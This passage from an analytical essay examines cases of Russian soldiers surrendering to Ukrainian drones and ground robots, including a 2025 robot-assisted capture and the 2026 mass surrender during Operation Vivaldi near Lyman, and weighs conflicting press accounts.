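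On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its ground robots "for the first time in history", according to the Kyiv Independent's *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops* (2025). FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives had struck a fortified position in the Kharkiv region. As another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the Russians held up a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided two survivors to the Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*.

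The early reports all relied on the brigade's announcement, which gave no date for the operation, as the Kharkiv outlet Gwara Media noted. A month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gave a more dramatic account, in which a robot fired a rocket and broadcast the message "Surrender or die", and seventeen Russians came out. Either the newspaper was describing another operation or the story had been exaggerated in retelling. The lower number seems safer because it comes from a report closer to the event.

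The brigade's machines forced Russian troops to surrender at a position that two assaults by neighbouring units had failed to take, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (2025). This spared Ukrainian soldiers the assault, but they were still needed to hold the position. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry went in after the surrender, and the brigade said that "our forces" had secured the ground.

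### The mass surrender near Lyman in 2026

The largest case comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman, in the north of the Donetsk region. Ukraine's Third Army Corps kept it secret until September 2026. *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026) reports that the operation had retaken 277 square kilometres and 16 villages by 14 October. The military journalist David Axe gives a much lower figure of about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres) in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (2026).

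The events happened in the order that the local reading of Putin's prediction implies. Ukraine reported that Russia lost more than 12,000 drones in the area in the operation's first stage. On 18 September the corps said that Russia had withdrawn Rubikon, the elite drone unit that had helped to drive Ukraine out of Kursk (Farrell, 2026, *Russia pulls elite drone unit from northern Donetsk Oblast after losses*). Ukrainian armoured vehicles then reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. The Institute for the Study of War took this as a sign that Ukraine had gained the advantage in drones (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*). Ten days after the report about Rubikon, Ukraine announced that it had captured more than 250 Russians in the operation's third phase.

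The corps' video shows dozens of men walking in single file through a forest under Ukrainian guard. Some say they "didn't want to die in vain" and describe eating bark and grass. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) note in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that CNN could not verify the footage or the number, but that prominent Russian military bloggers demanded answers from their own leadership about the command failures and shortages behind the surrenders. Those bloggers had no obvious reason to help Ukraine exaggerate, so a large surrender very probably took place.

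Petro Horbatenko, the corps' chief of staff, attributed the surrenders to hunger and encirclement. In NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water*, he says that whole units surrendered with their officers, and that their commanders had assured them until late on that they were safely behind Russian lines. Infantry did much of the encircling. Terajima describes soldiers who crossed a minefield and a river, slipped behind the Russians and blocked their escape. Sleiman (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 26, 2026*, reports that Ukrainian strikes also hit supply routes and the vehicles bringing reinforcements.

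Ground robots also helped. Ukraine dropped some, armed with heavy guns, more than 10 km behind Russian lines and used them to attack by remote control. Others cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe (2026) points out in *Armored assaults aren't dead*. The Ukrainians who use these robots seem to agree. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, Ryan (2026) quotes an article by David Kirichenko and a co-author, Xen: "Infantry wins wars, but we protect our infantry".

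Russia's loss of drones probably helped Ukraine to surround the Russian troops, who gave up because they were surrounded without food. With enough drones, Russia could have seen the Ukrainian infantry moving in behind its troops, attacked the armoured vehicles and perhaps dropped food to the men who were cut off. Russia still had some drones, at least early on, since one of the soldiers Terajima interviewed was hunted by FPV drones after he crossed the river. It is also unclear whether Ukrainian drones destroyed the 12,000 Russian drones that Ukraine counted. The corps said that Russia's specialised drone units had lost many "qualified personnel", so part of Ukraine's success came from killing pilots, as Russia's had at Kursk.

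### Who gave up, and whether they had lost their drones

Nagorno-Karabakh is the only case in which a government accepted defeat, and that government had hardly any drones to begin with. In Ukraine, those who surrendered were a conscript named Anitin, a couple of men in a dugout, and several encircled units with their officers. Of these, only the units near Lyman surrendered after their side had lost a contest between drones, and they also had no food and no way out. Anitin and the men in the dugout surrendered because a Ukrainian machine was about to kill them, not because they lacked a Russian drone, though one might have helped them by finding the pilot.

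These cases are better evidence for a simpler claim than Putin's, that people will surrender when an enemy's drones can reach them and they cannot hit back or get away. The same is true of artillery and aircraft. Drones also carry cameras and can deliver messages, so the enemy can see that a man wants to surrender, spare him and show him where to walk.

In the autumn of 2026, drones fought drones in a way closer to what Putin had described. *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* (Forces News) reports that a Russian unit released footage that it said showed 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking its positions with no infantry behind them. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones won the fight. Nobody surrendered, because Ukraine had sent no soldiers. Axe expects the Russian win to matter little, because Ukraine is building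 ground robots by the tens of thousands.
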